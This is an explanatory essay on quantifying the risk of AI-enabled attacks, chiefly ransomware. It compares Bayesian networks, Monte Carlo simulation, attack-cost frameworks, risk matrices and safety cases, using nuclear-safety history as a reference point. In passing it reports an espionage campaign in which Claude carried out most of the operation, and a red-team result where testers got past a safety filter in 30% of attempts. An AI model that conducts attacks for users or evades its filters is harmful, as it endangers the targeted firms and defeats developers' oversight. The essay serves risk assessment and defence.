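Most people who commission a threat model want to know what would happen if somebody changed something. This is a different question from the ones that updating answers. When a gang breaks into a firm by its own efforts, the break-in is evidence that the firm is weak, and the chance of spreading goes up to 0.82. Now suppose that a dishonest employee at a randomly chosen firm sells the gang a password. The gang is in, but its success says nothing about the firm's defences, and the chance of spreading is still 0.5. (An AI model that helped gangs get into firms they would otherwise have failed to enter would raise the same problem.)

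The direction of the arrows determines what the network predicts about a change. An analyst could redraw the diagram with an arrow from "gang can get in" to "quality of defence" and another from "quality of defence" to "gang can spread". With suitable tables, this network gives the same answers as the original to every question about evidence, including 0.9, 0.82 and 0.41. So records of ordinary attacks could not show which diagram is right, however many an analyst collected.

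Then a government asks what would happen if it made every small firm adopt strong defences. In the original network, the chances of getting in and of spreading both fall to 0.1, and the annual loss falls to $1.6 million. In the redrawn network, defence has no effect on getting in, so only the chance of spreading falls, and the loss is $8 million. Common sense favours the original, because defences are more likely to affect break-ins than the other way round. It is much less help in deciding which way the influence runs between variables such as a gang's skill and its choice of target.

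Networks that look alike can support different inferences. Murray and colleagues' network combines conditional probabilities into one overall probability of success. They say it "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as using success at one stage to work out the chance of success at another. It does include one causal arrow, from AI capability to each stage, because the specialists estimated what attackers could do if they had a given model. But it isn't built to show what else would change if a defender improved defences at one stage.

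Jackson and colleagues also want to use a network to find which defensive measure reduces risk the most, and they describe its arrows as causal relationships. For this to work, the arrows have to be right. Touzet and colleagues call the structure of the graph a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully. Jackson and colleagues accept that validation is difficult and propose several tests, including whether specialists think the model measures what it should and whether it would have predicted cases such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign from the data available beforehand. A network could pass both tests and still be wrong about the effect of a new defence. Better evidence would come from comparing what happened at firms that adopted the defence with what happened at similar firms that didn't.

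### From single numbers to ranges

So far every input has been a single number, but nobody could know that there are exactly 100 gangs. Suppose the analyst is unsure about the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the loss per success, and each is equally likely to be a third of the original figure, equal to it, or three times as large. To keep the arithmetic short, this example returns to the independent steps and the $40 million estimate.

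The three inputs can combine in 27 ways. The median annual loss is still $40 million, because for every combination that gives a higher loss, another gives a loss lower by the same factor. The mean, however, is about $121 million. When all three inputs are high, the loss is $1.08 billion. This combination has a probability of only 1 in 27, but it alone adds $40 million to the mean. The combination in which all three are low can't offset it, because a loss can't fall below zero. Multiplying uncertain quantities tends to produce a lopsided distribution like this one, and the more uncertain the quantities are, the further apart the mean and median become. In the ransomware model that Murray and colleagues gave to human specialists, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

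Real inputs can take any value within a range, so an analyst can't list every combination. A Monte Carlo simulation samples the combinations instead. The computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of losses, from which the analyst can find the mean, the median or the chance of exceeding some limit. In a Bayesian network, the computer draws values for the root nodes first and then for the nodes that depend on them.

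Before any of this, the analyst has to turn each specialist's answers into a distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which can lean to either side but always stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, they use a relative of it known as PERT. If *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

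Suppose a specialist says that there are at least 20 gangs, at most 1,000, and most likely 100. PERT gives a mean of 237 gangs, which at $400,000 of damage per gang means an expected loss of $95 million a year. A triangular distribution, another common choice, has a mean equal to the simple average of the same three numbers, which gives 373 gangs and $149 million. Murray and colleagues don't treat the stated lowest and highest values as hard limits. They fit *a* and *b* to the specialist's stated confidence in the range, which is sensible but is one more choice that affects the result.

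Sampling can also bring back the independence problem. If the program draws each input separately, it will often pair one specialist's high estimate of the number of gangs with another's low estimate of the damage. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs in each draw from the same specialist. Another remedy is a copula, a mathematical function that describes how inputs vary together while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged.

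Researchers disagree about whether Monte Carlo simulation suits a field with so little data. Jackson and colleagues list it as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but say that it typically needs established historical data to set the distributions. Touzet and colleagues recommend it for cases where data are scarce, with expert judgement supplying the distributions. This is possible, as they say, because a simulation can use distributions from any source, and Murray and colleagues use one to calculate the results of their Bayesian network. But they also note the usual danger of "garbage in, garbage out". Running 10,000 draws produces a smooth curve but adds no information about gangs beyond what the specialists supplied.

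That curve also combines uncertainty from ordinary variation, since gangs have good and bad years, with uncertainty from ignorance, since nobody knows how many gangs there are. Touzet and colleagues, drawing on the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, describe a more informative alternative, a family of curves whose spread shows how far the sources, such as different specialists, disagree.

### Where each format hides its assumptions

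Trees and Bayesian networks each require the author to write down something that a story can leave out, and mistakes can go unnoticed in different places in each.

| Format | What the author has to write down | Where assumptions hide |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Every fork after the first attempt, and a loss for each ending | Forks that nobody drew; the order of events |
| Fault tree | One exact top event, its immediate causes, and the gates that join them | Causes that the analyst thought unrealistic; shared causes under an AND gate |
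| Attack tree | The attacker's goal, the alternative routes, and a value for each | Routes that nobody thought of; values that have gone out of date |
| Formula with a few factors | Number of groups, attempts, probability of success, loss | A single route; independent steps; no loss from failed attempts |
| Bayesian network | Which variables influence which, and a probability for every combination of parents | Missing arrows; arrows that point the wrong way |
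| Monte Carlo simulation | A distribution for every uncertain input | The shape of the distribution; inputs that vary together |

All of them also depend on where the analyst sets the boundary of the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for American nuclear regulators, uses a telephone as an example. An analyst studying a quiet bell need only look at the telephone on the desk, but one studying static on the line has to include the wires outside and perhaps much more. In the ransomware model, an analyst who sets the boundary at the firm's own network will treat the trade in stolen passwords as fixed, so the model will leave out police action against the sellers as a possible remedy.

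The analyst must also decide how much detail to include. In the experience of Stamatelatos and colleagues, people make fault trees too deep more often than too shallow. A valve has over a hundred parts, most of them with hardly any failure data. Breaking "getting in" down into every known trick would cause a similar problem, because firms seldom report which trick worked, let alone how many times it had failed.

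Most of these models also treat success as yes or no. A gang might encrypt the invoices but miss the orders, so the firm ships late for a week and refuses to pay. The event tree has to count this as either a success costing $250,000 or a failure costing $10,000. Murray and colleagues call their own yes-or-no steps a "first-order approximation", and note that it leaves out both partial success and steps that help an attack without being essential to it. An analyst can add a third state, such as "some files encrypted", to any node of a Bayesian network, but each added state makes the conditional tables longer.

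Conditional probability tables grow quickly. A node with one yes-or-no parent needs two rows, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Suppose the chance of spreading depends on three levels of defence, five levels of gang skill, whether anybody is watching the network, and four types of firm. The table then needs 120 rows, and there may be no data for most of them. The analyst can ask specialists to fill in all 120, or can delete some arrows until the table is a manageable size. Deleting an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. If the analyst deletes the arrows from "quality of defence", the model again treats getting in and spreading as independent, and the estimated annual loss returns to $40 million.

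## The case for putting numbers on threat models

The difference between a ransomware estimate of $40 million and one of $65.6 million matters only if somebody will act on the estimate. The main groups that think people should act on such estimates are SaferAI, the non-profit where Murray and Touzet work, and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, which published the work of Jackson and colleagues. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a more cautious case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They distinguish capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) from risk thresholds (limits on the likelihood and severity of harm). They prefer risk thresholds in principle, but for now they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

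### What an estimate adds to a test score

The same capability can do very different amounts of harm depending on how many attackers use it. Suppose that an AI model raises the ransomware gangs' chance of gaining administrator privileges from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the rest of the $40 million calculation stays the same. If all 100 gangs use the model, the annual loss rises by $20 million. If only ten do, it rises by $2 million. The model's score on a hacking test is the same in both cases. Koessler and colleagues think that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglect how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. Estimating the likelihood can therefore justify looser thresholds as well as stricter ones.

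A company that has estimated the harm can also work out how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose it will accept at most $5 million a year in extra ransomware losses. Keeping half the gangs away from the model would leave an increase of $10 million, and keeping three quarters of them away would just meet the limit. A company with no figure for harm could call either safeguard "strong", and nobody could show that one of them falls short. A limit usually has to cover many scenarios, so each gets only a share of it. For example, US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one combined limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same total.

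Estimates in dollars or deaths make it possible to compare very different risks. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other, and may misallocate its safety staff as a result. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could discover this from the estimates alone, without any threshold. They also warn that the comparison has to use absolute amounts, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

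An analyst can also find out which step of an attack matters most. When probabilities multiply, doubling any one doubles the loss, but some have more room to rise than others. Encryption already succeeds eight times in ten, so an AI model that made it certain would raise the annual loss only from $40 million to $50 million. A model that made gaining privileges certain would raise it to $100 million. Testers should therefore look at privileges first, unless they have reason to think AI won't help much there. Murray and colleagues use a similar analysis to decide what to study next. They find the input whose uncertainty most raises the top of the estimated range.

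Another argument for numbers is that a forecast containing one can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI models help people with hacking tasks, so that they don't have to wait for annual damage figures. One of their models also predicts a "substantial" rise in double-extortion attacks per gang, in which the gang both encrypts files and threatens to publish them, once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws. They think security firms would be able to see the rise, but admit that its cause would be hard to establish because AI models and attack trends are both changing quickly. Forecasts of rare disasters are also much harder to test than forecasts of common crimes. If an analyst expects an attack once a century, thirty years without one are little evidence against the forecast.

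Finally, specialists who disagree about a total can go through the inputs and find out why. Suppose one expects annual losses of $40 million and another expects $400 million, but they agree about everything except the number of gangs. They can stop arguing about AI and look for better evidence on how many gangs there are. Specialists might also agree on every input but disagree about the formula, and they would then know that the formula is the source of their disagreement.

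### The trouble with companies' thresholds

Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in AI developers' frameworks and found that most were yes-or-no cut-offs. A model that falls just short of the stated ability counts as safe, even though tests often miss what a determined attacker could do by combining the model with other tools. A company that used numerical estimates would still need a cut-off, because it must either release a model or hold it back. But executives who hear that there is a 40% chance that a model is over the threshold will probably ask for more testing, which they may not do if they hear only that it is "below threshold".

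The undefined qualifiers are as common as the cut-offs. Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" and Amazon's to "material uplift", and Jackson and colleagues worry that the meaning of such words will drift as models improve. A few developers have been more specific. Magic, which builds AI models for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Outsiders could check a model against either figure, though neither is a probability.

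Their most serious complaint is that most frameworks use already available AI systems as the baseline for judging a new model. Suppose each new model adds 10% to expected ransomware losses and every company regards 10% as acceptable. After ten releases, expected losses have grown from $40 million to about $104 million, and no model has crossed a threshold.

Quantification doesn't solve this by itself. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold also needs a baseline, and that it is unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems, or only those of competitors. If it includes the harm that competitors are expected to cause, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The remedy is to keep the baseline fixed at some date, which a company could do without estimating any probabilities.

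### The Reactor Safety Study

Advocates of quantification often appeal to the history of nuclear power, where officials had to judge the risk of an accident that had never happened. The first attempts were crude. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report known as WASH-740 estimated that a reactor that lost its coolant, emergency cooling and containment could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body that promoted nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

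In 1972 the AEC started a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They drew event trees of possible accidents and used fault trees to estimate the probabilities at the forks. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over the project by the time they finished, and it published the results in 1975 as WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study*.

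The executive summary was reassuring. With 100 plants running, it put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. Other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. Readers had to look at the notes under the graphs to learn that the probabilities might be five times too high or too low. According to a footnote, the graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer.

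The government used the study as proof that reactors were safe, according to a summary of *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. That same year the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an account by the NRC's historian, reports that the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the executive summary's "soothing tones". They also concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. In early 1979 the NRC disavowed the executive summary. It did not reject the method but told its staff to use it with caution, and one senior official remembered a "chilling effect" on them.

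Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, for new reactor designs and for deciding what to inspect.

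### What the study got right

The study's great success was ranking the dangers. Traditional safety analysis concentrated on a few severe accidents, such as the break of a major coolant pipe. A fault tree without numbers could have included small leaks, but only as one entry in a very long list. Small leaks moved towards the top only after the study estimated how often they would happen and how often operators would respond badly. This is good evidence that quantification helps people find the step that matters most.

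Touzet and colleagues write that Three Mile Island "validated the need" for this kind of modelling, which is fair, but the accident is much weaker evidence that the probabilities were right. WASH-1400 put the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to the same copy of Wikipedia. American reactors of the types it covered had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If the estimate was correct, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. The accident melted only part of the core, and events with a 2% chance do happen, but if anything the accident suggests that the estimate was too low. The study's warning about small leaks had also been in print for more than three years without preventing the accident.

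The history also shows that an estimate can be less useful when the people who produce it want it to be low. AEC officials had hoped to convince the public that reactors were safe, and the NRC's historian thinks risk assessment became more useful once it no longer had to serve that purpose. An AI company that estimates the risk of its own model is in much the same position. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but they accept that it also gives the company a reason to find less risk. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one part of the attack, which would make it harder for any of them to steer the total.

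### Safety targets in nuclear power and aviation

Once regulators trust the estimates enough, they can set numerical targets. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. In Britain, nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In several industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

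These targets are less objective than they look. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The limits ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their targets from other industries or countries. WASH-1400 left the judgement of what risk was acceptable to society at large. Any government that sets a limit on harm from AI will also have to judge what risk is acceptable, which a risk model cannot determine.

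Regulators in these industries use pass-or-fail rules as well as probabilities. A nuclear operator must show that its plant can survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely they are, even if an important safety system fails at the same time. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in safety in such industries, but it is hard to know how large a part because these rules applied as well.

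### Does the comparison with AI hold?

No commercial reactor of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had ever melted down, but valves and pumps had failed often enough for the NRC to publish an appendix of failure data with the study. The team could combine these failure rates into an estimate of the risk of a meltdown, though the limited data left them very uncertain. Nobody has comparable records of how often gangs with AI models fail at each step of an attack. Unlike reactor parts, attackers also choose their targets and change their methods. Operators can collect data on the same reactor design for decades, whereas companies often replace an AI model within months.

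The comparison is closer for some threats than for others. Ransomware gangs attack often, and security firms investigate many of the attacks, so analysts can check at least some of their figures for attacks that don't use AI. Jackson and colleagues think this evidence makes cyber risk particularly suitable for Bayesian networks. There are far fewer biological attacks to learn from.

Advocates reply that the early nuclear estimates were poor too, and that they improved because people published them. They were plainly poor, and the difference between the 1957 figure and the 1975 study fits the advocates' explanation. Critics could only believe or disbelieve the 1957 poll of experts, but Lewis's reviewers could object to particular calculations in WASH-1400. An AI company that announces only that its model is "below threshold" gives its critics about as much to work with as the AEC did in 1957.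 Still, publication was only part of what happened in nuclear power. The regulator was also willing to appoint a critical review of its own study, and a serious accident revived interest in the method.

American nuclear regulators use their safety goals mainly to set general requirements for plants, and only indirectly to judge individual cases. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. A company would first decide how much extra harm is too much, then use a risk model to estimate the test score at which an AI model would exceed that limit, and base its release decisions mainly on whether a model reaches that score. Outsiders could rerun the test without trusting a new risk estimate each time. But if the company had assumed there were ten gangs when there were really 100, it would have set the score too high, and rerunning the test would not reveal the mistake.

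## The case for structure without precise probabilities

The *Reactor Safety Study* identified small coolant leaks as a major danger even though its probabilities were very uncertain. This suggests that rough estimates are often enough to find the step that matters, once someone has written down the steps and how they depend on one another. People who take this middle view would postpone precise probabilities, or replace them with something easier to estimate, such as what each step costs an attacker. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question".

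A list of steps also stays accurate longer than a probability. A ransomware gang has to gain administrator privileges whichever AI model it uses, but its chance of succeeding may change with every new model.

### Pricing an attack

Finding an unknown flaw in software can take an expert months, so few groups can afford attacks that need one. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger from AI is a collapse in such costs. It proposes tracking these costs as statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and repricing it as AI models improve.

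To fill the basket, they analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. Attackers had used AI to look up published software flaws, add encryption to malicious code, and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. The team also drew on records of major breaches, and chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

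- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting
- "zero-day" attacks, which use flaws that the software's makers don't know about

Next, ten Google specialists in breaking into computers estimated how much work and money a typical Google security expert would need, without AI, to repeat each phase of thirteen damaging attacks. The attacks dated from 2010 onwards and included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the work into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

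| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs it from outside | 3 | 6% |
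| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |

These shares limit how much AI can save an attacker. A model that made weaponization free would cut the cost of a typical attack by about a third, while one that made installation free would hardly change it. Testers can therefore decide which stages to test first without estimating any probabilities.

But the figures are fragile. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds. The list of bottlenecks also depends on how the analyst divides the attack into phases, since a phase that accounts for 12% of the cost would drop off the list if the analyst split it into two equal parts. And because the specialists priced only attacks that had done, or could have done, enormous damage, their answers show little about how often attackers fail.

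### What the tests found

For their tests, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The challenges were unpublished, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each one, the model had to find a hidden piece of text (a "flag") using at most 30 commands.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the twelve hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on an approach that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI models of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote more cautiously that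 models used in isolation were unlikely to give attackers such abilities.

That was in April 2025, and it does not show what later models can do. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported later that year, Claude carried out most of the operation by itself.

The results by skill are harder to interpret. The model solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection, 30% of those on writing malware, 11% of those on reconnaissance and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues stress the evasion result, because other tests of AI models tend to neglect that skill. Yet they say evasion matters mostly during installation and command and control, the two cheapest phases in their survey. Going by cost alone, the malware result should worry them more. Their emphasis on evasion still makes sense, because an attacker who avoids detection is more likely to succeed, even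 if the attack costs the same. A probability of success would measure that advantage directly, whereas cost is a poor measure of it.

The framework was also meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, but the published results are solve rates and a heat map of where costs might fall. Estimating a saving from a solve rate requires a further judgement. A model that writes working malware three times in ten might save a skilled criminal weeks, but it might save a beginner nothing if the beginner can't tell which three attempts work.

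### From hazard to harm without numbers

Threat models can leave out costs as well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six risks, which range from biological weapons to war between states that are racing to develop AI. It first classifies each risk along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** does anybody mean to cause the harm?
- **Competency:** does the AI cause harm by working well or by failing?
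- **Entity:** do people act, or AI systems, or both?
- **Polarity:** is there one AI agent or several that interact?
- **Linearity:** do the causes form a simple chain, or are there feedback loops?
- **Reach:** does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others?
- **Order:** does the harm follow directly, or as a reaction to some earlier effect?

The answers suggest safeguards. If the harm is intentional, for instance, a developer can check who its customers are.

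The second step is to trace a causal chain from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that can hack, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can limit the model's abilities at the start of the chain, and others can strengthen defences or contain the damage further along.

The chain looks different for a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems displace workers until people can no longer earn a living. The hazard is an AI model that does many jobs well, which is what most customers want. Few people would agree to remove it, so most of the safeguards have to come later in the chain, such as making sure that people without jobs can still meet their needs. The diagram supports this conclusion without any numbers.

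The classification is less useful for telling risks apart. Cyberattacks and attacks with biological or chemical weapons get the same label on six of the seven dimensions, although a cyberattack might close a factory for a week and a biological or chemical attack might kill millions. The labels are also debatable. For example, the paper classifies the harm from a biological attack as staying with those involved, which is odd for a disease that could spread to anyone.

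### Likelihood and severity in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, want estimates of likelihood and severity, but only to within about an order of magnitude. Their method is a spreadsheet based on risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors work through an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They write scenarios for each, break each scenario into steps, and estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it.

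Assessors then place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands. The severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of damage. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. An assessor who can't say whether an attack has a 2% or a 6% chance of happening can still put it in the band from 1% to 10%.

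Teams make their estimates separately and then discuss any large differences. To avoid underestimating the risk, they choose the highest rating that its supporters can still justify. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions, and Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this record is more valuable than precision.

However, bands don't remove the uncertainty in a long chain. If each of three steps has a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range covers three likelihood bands, and the assessor has to pick one.

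### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The table that combines the bands is a risk matrix, a device that companies and governments have used for decades. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. This can happen in the matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues:

| | Deaths if it happens | Probability | Risk level | Expected deaths |
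|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1,000 | 2% | 6 | 20 |
| Risk B | 3 million | 0.05% | 5 | 1,500 |

Risk A gets the higher rating, although risk B has 75 times as many expected deaths. The error looks even worse in light of Kaplan and Garrick's objection to relying on expected values, because risk B is also the rare catastrophe.

The mistake arises because risk B is near the top of its severity band, which runs from 40,000 to 3.5 million deaths. The matrix gives the same rating to 40,000 deaths at a probability of 0.01% and to nearly 3.5 million deaths at almost 0.1%, though the expected deaths are 4 in the first case and close to 3,500 in the second. Cox calls this "range compression".

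Redrawing the bands can't fully solve the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a chart of probability against impact, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the boxes are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to cut through boxes. A risk just above the curve in a low-rated box is larger than one just below it in a high-rated box. The errors are worst when the severe risks are the rare ones, and Cox shows that a matrix can then do worse than ranking risks at random. Threats from AI probably follow this pattern, ranging from frequent but less severe frauds to a rare but severe pandemic.

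Cox's minimum requirement is that every risk in the top category should be larger than any risk in the bottom one. The matrix of Wisakanto and colleagues meets this requirement when risk is measured in expected deaths. Every risk at level 9 has at least 350,000 expected deaths, and every risk at level 0 has fewer than one. Assessors can trust the matrix to separate the extremes, but not to rank a level 5 risk correctly against a level 6 risk.

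Practitioners have defended matrices on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced people use them, but finds them effective for getting timely results from a workshop. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman describes a more careful version from crewed spaceflight, where engineers define each level in specific technical terms for each type of risk and a board gathers data before choosing a box. This would make the choice of box more consistent, but the matrix would still rank some risks wrongly. A simpler remedy, for anyone who has already estimated a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths, is to report both numbers along with the rating.

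### Safety cases

A causal chain sets out how harm could happen. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Suppose a developer claims that selling access to a new model won't appreciably increase ransomware losses. It might argue that the model gives little help with gaining administrator privileges and that filters block most requests for such help, and it would need separate evidence for each of these claims.

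The developer can use a causal chain to find out which claims its safety case needs. If the chain shows that gangs could also use the model to write deceptive emails, a safety case that covers only administrator privileges is incomplete. The same evidence can also be used in both formats. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can use that figure to estimate the likelihood of one step in a chain, and the developer must address it in the safety case.

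One common argument is that a model lacks an ability the attack requires. Gemini's 39 failures would only weakly support this argument, because an attacker could give the model better tools or more than 30 commands. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to demonstrate an ability doesn't prove it is absent.

They also see two weaknesses in safety cases generally. A developer may define the setting so narrowly that it excludes the awkward risks, and a single false claim can invalidate the whole argument. A false claim is less serious if the developer has several independent safeguards and argues for each separately. An overly narrow setting is harder to fix from inside the company, since the people who write the case also choose its boundaries.

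### Comparing threats and accepting the remaining risk

Suppose that a new model would cut the cost of a ransomware attack by a third and the cost of a biological attack by a tenth. These figures don't show which threat should get the safety team's attention, because they leave out how many more attacks would follow and how much damage each would do. Even the increase in ransomware losses depends on what limits the gangs. If they are short of working time, a saving of a third lets them attack 50% more firms, and the $40 million annual loss in the earlier calculation rises to $60 million. If they are short of ransom negotiators, the loss may not rise at all.

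Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold in terms of expected harm, so someone would still have to convert the solve rates and costs from its 2025 framework into harm. Murray and colleagues built their cyber models to do this.

Bands allow a rough comparison between unlike threats, but only with an exchange rate between different kinds of damage. In most of Wisakanto and colleagues' severity bands, one death corresponds to $10 million. Regulators often have to choose such a figure, and this one isn't unreasonable, but a company that uses the spreadsheet adopts it even if nobody there has thought about it.

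Deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable takes a further judgement. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for controlled release and a red zone in which development or release should stop. The zones make clear what follows from a rating, but somebody has to set the boundaries between them. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and it concluded that stronger claims would need more detailed threat modelling.

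A company could use Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix in a similar way, and refuse to release any model with a scenario at level 7 or above. But level 7 covers everything from 70 expected deaths to almost 5 million. To decide whether a scenario just below that limit was acceptable, executives would have to go back to the estimates behind the rating.

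## The case against probabilities for attackers and unprecedented events

An assessor who gives an attack a probability range of 1% to 10% is still putting a probability on somebody's decision. Some sceptics think this is a mistake in principle, because attackers look at the defences before they decide. Others point out that the worst attacks have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Either objection can apply without the other. The first applies to ransomware gangs, which adapt constantly but leave a long record of attacks. The second applies to an asteroid strike on a city, which would be unprecedented but involve no adversary.

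### An attacker who changes targets

Suppose that a terrorist group will attack one of two buildings. A successful attack on the first causes a loss of 100, in whatever unit, and a successful attack on the second causes a loss of 80. Each attack works half the time. Specialists study the group and estimate a 70% chance that it will choose the first building and a 30% chance that it will choose the second. The expected loss is

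$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 80 = 47$$

The government then guards the first building so well that an attack there succeeds only one time in ten. If the analyst keeps the 70% and 30% probabilities unchanged, the expected loss falls by 28, to 19. But a group that notices the new guards will attack the second building instead, which makes the expected loss 0.5 × 80 = 40, a reduction of only 7.

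An analyst who makes this mistake may also recommend the wrong defence. Suppose the same budget could be split between the two buildings, as long as the reductions in the chance of a successful attack add up to 0.4. Lowering that chance to about 0.27 at the first building and 0.33 at the second makes them equally attractive targets, with an expected loss of 26.7 at either.

| Defence | Expected loss if the group's choices stay at 70% and 30% | Expected loss if the group picks the more damaging target |
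|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 50 |
| Everything on the first building | 19 | 40 |
| Divided between the two | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Spending everything on the first building looks best if the attackers' choice of target is treated as fixed, but dividing the money is much better against a group that chooses its target after seeing the defences.

Real attackers probably fall between the two columns. If there is an even chance that a group planning to attack the first building will notice the guards and switch, the expected loss is 29.5. Dividing the money is better once that chance exceeds about 37%. A government that divides it doesn't need to know which building the group prefers, because the expected loss is the same either way. This supports the sceptics' position, although the calculation still requires a loss and a chance of success for each building.

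### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns an American study of biological attacks. In 2004 a presidential directive ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat every two years. DHS completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. DHS then asked the Council to review the assessment.

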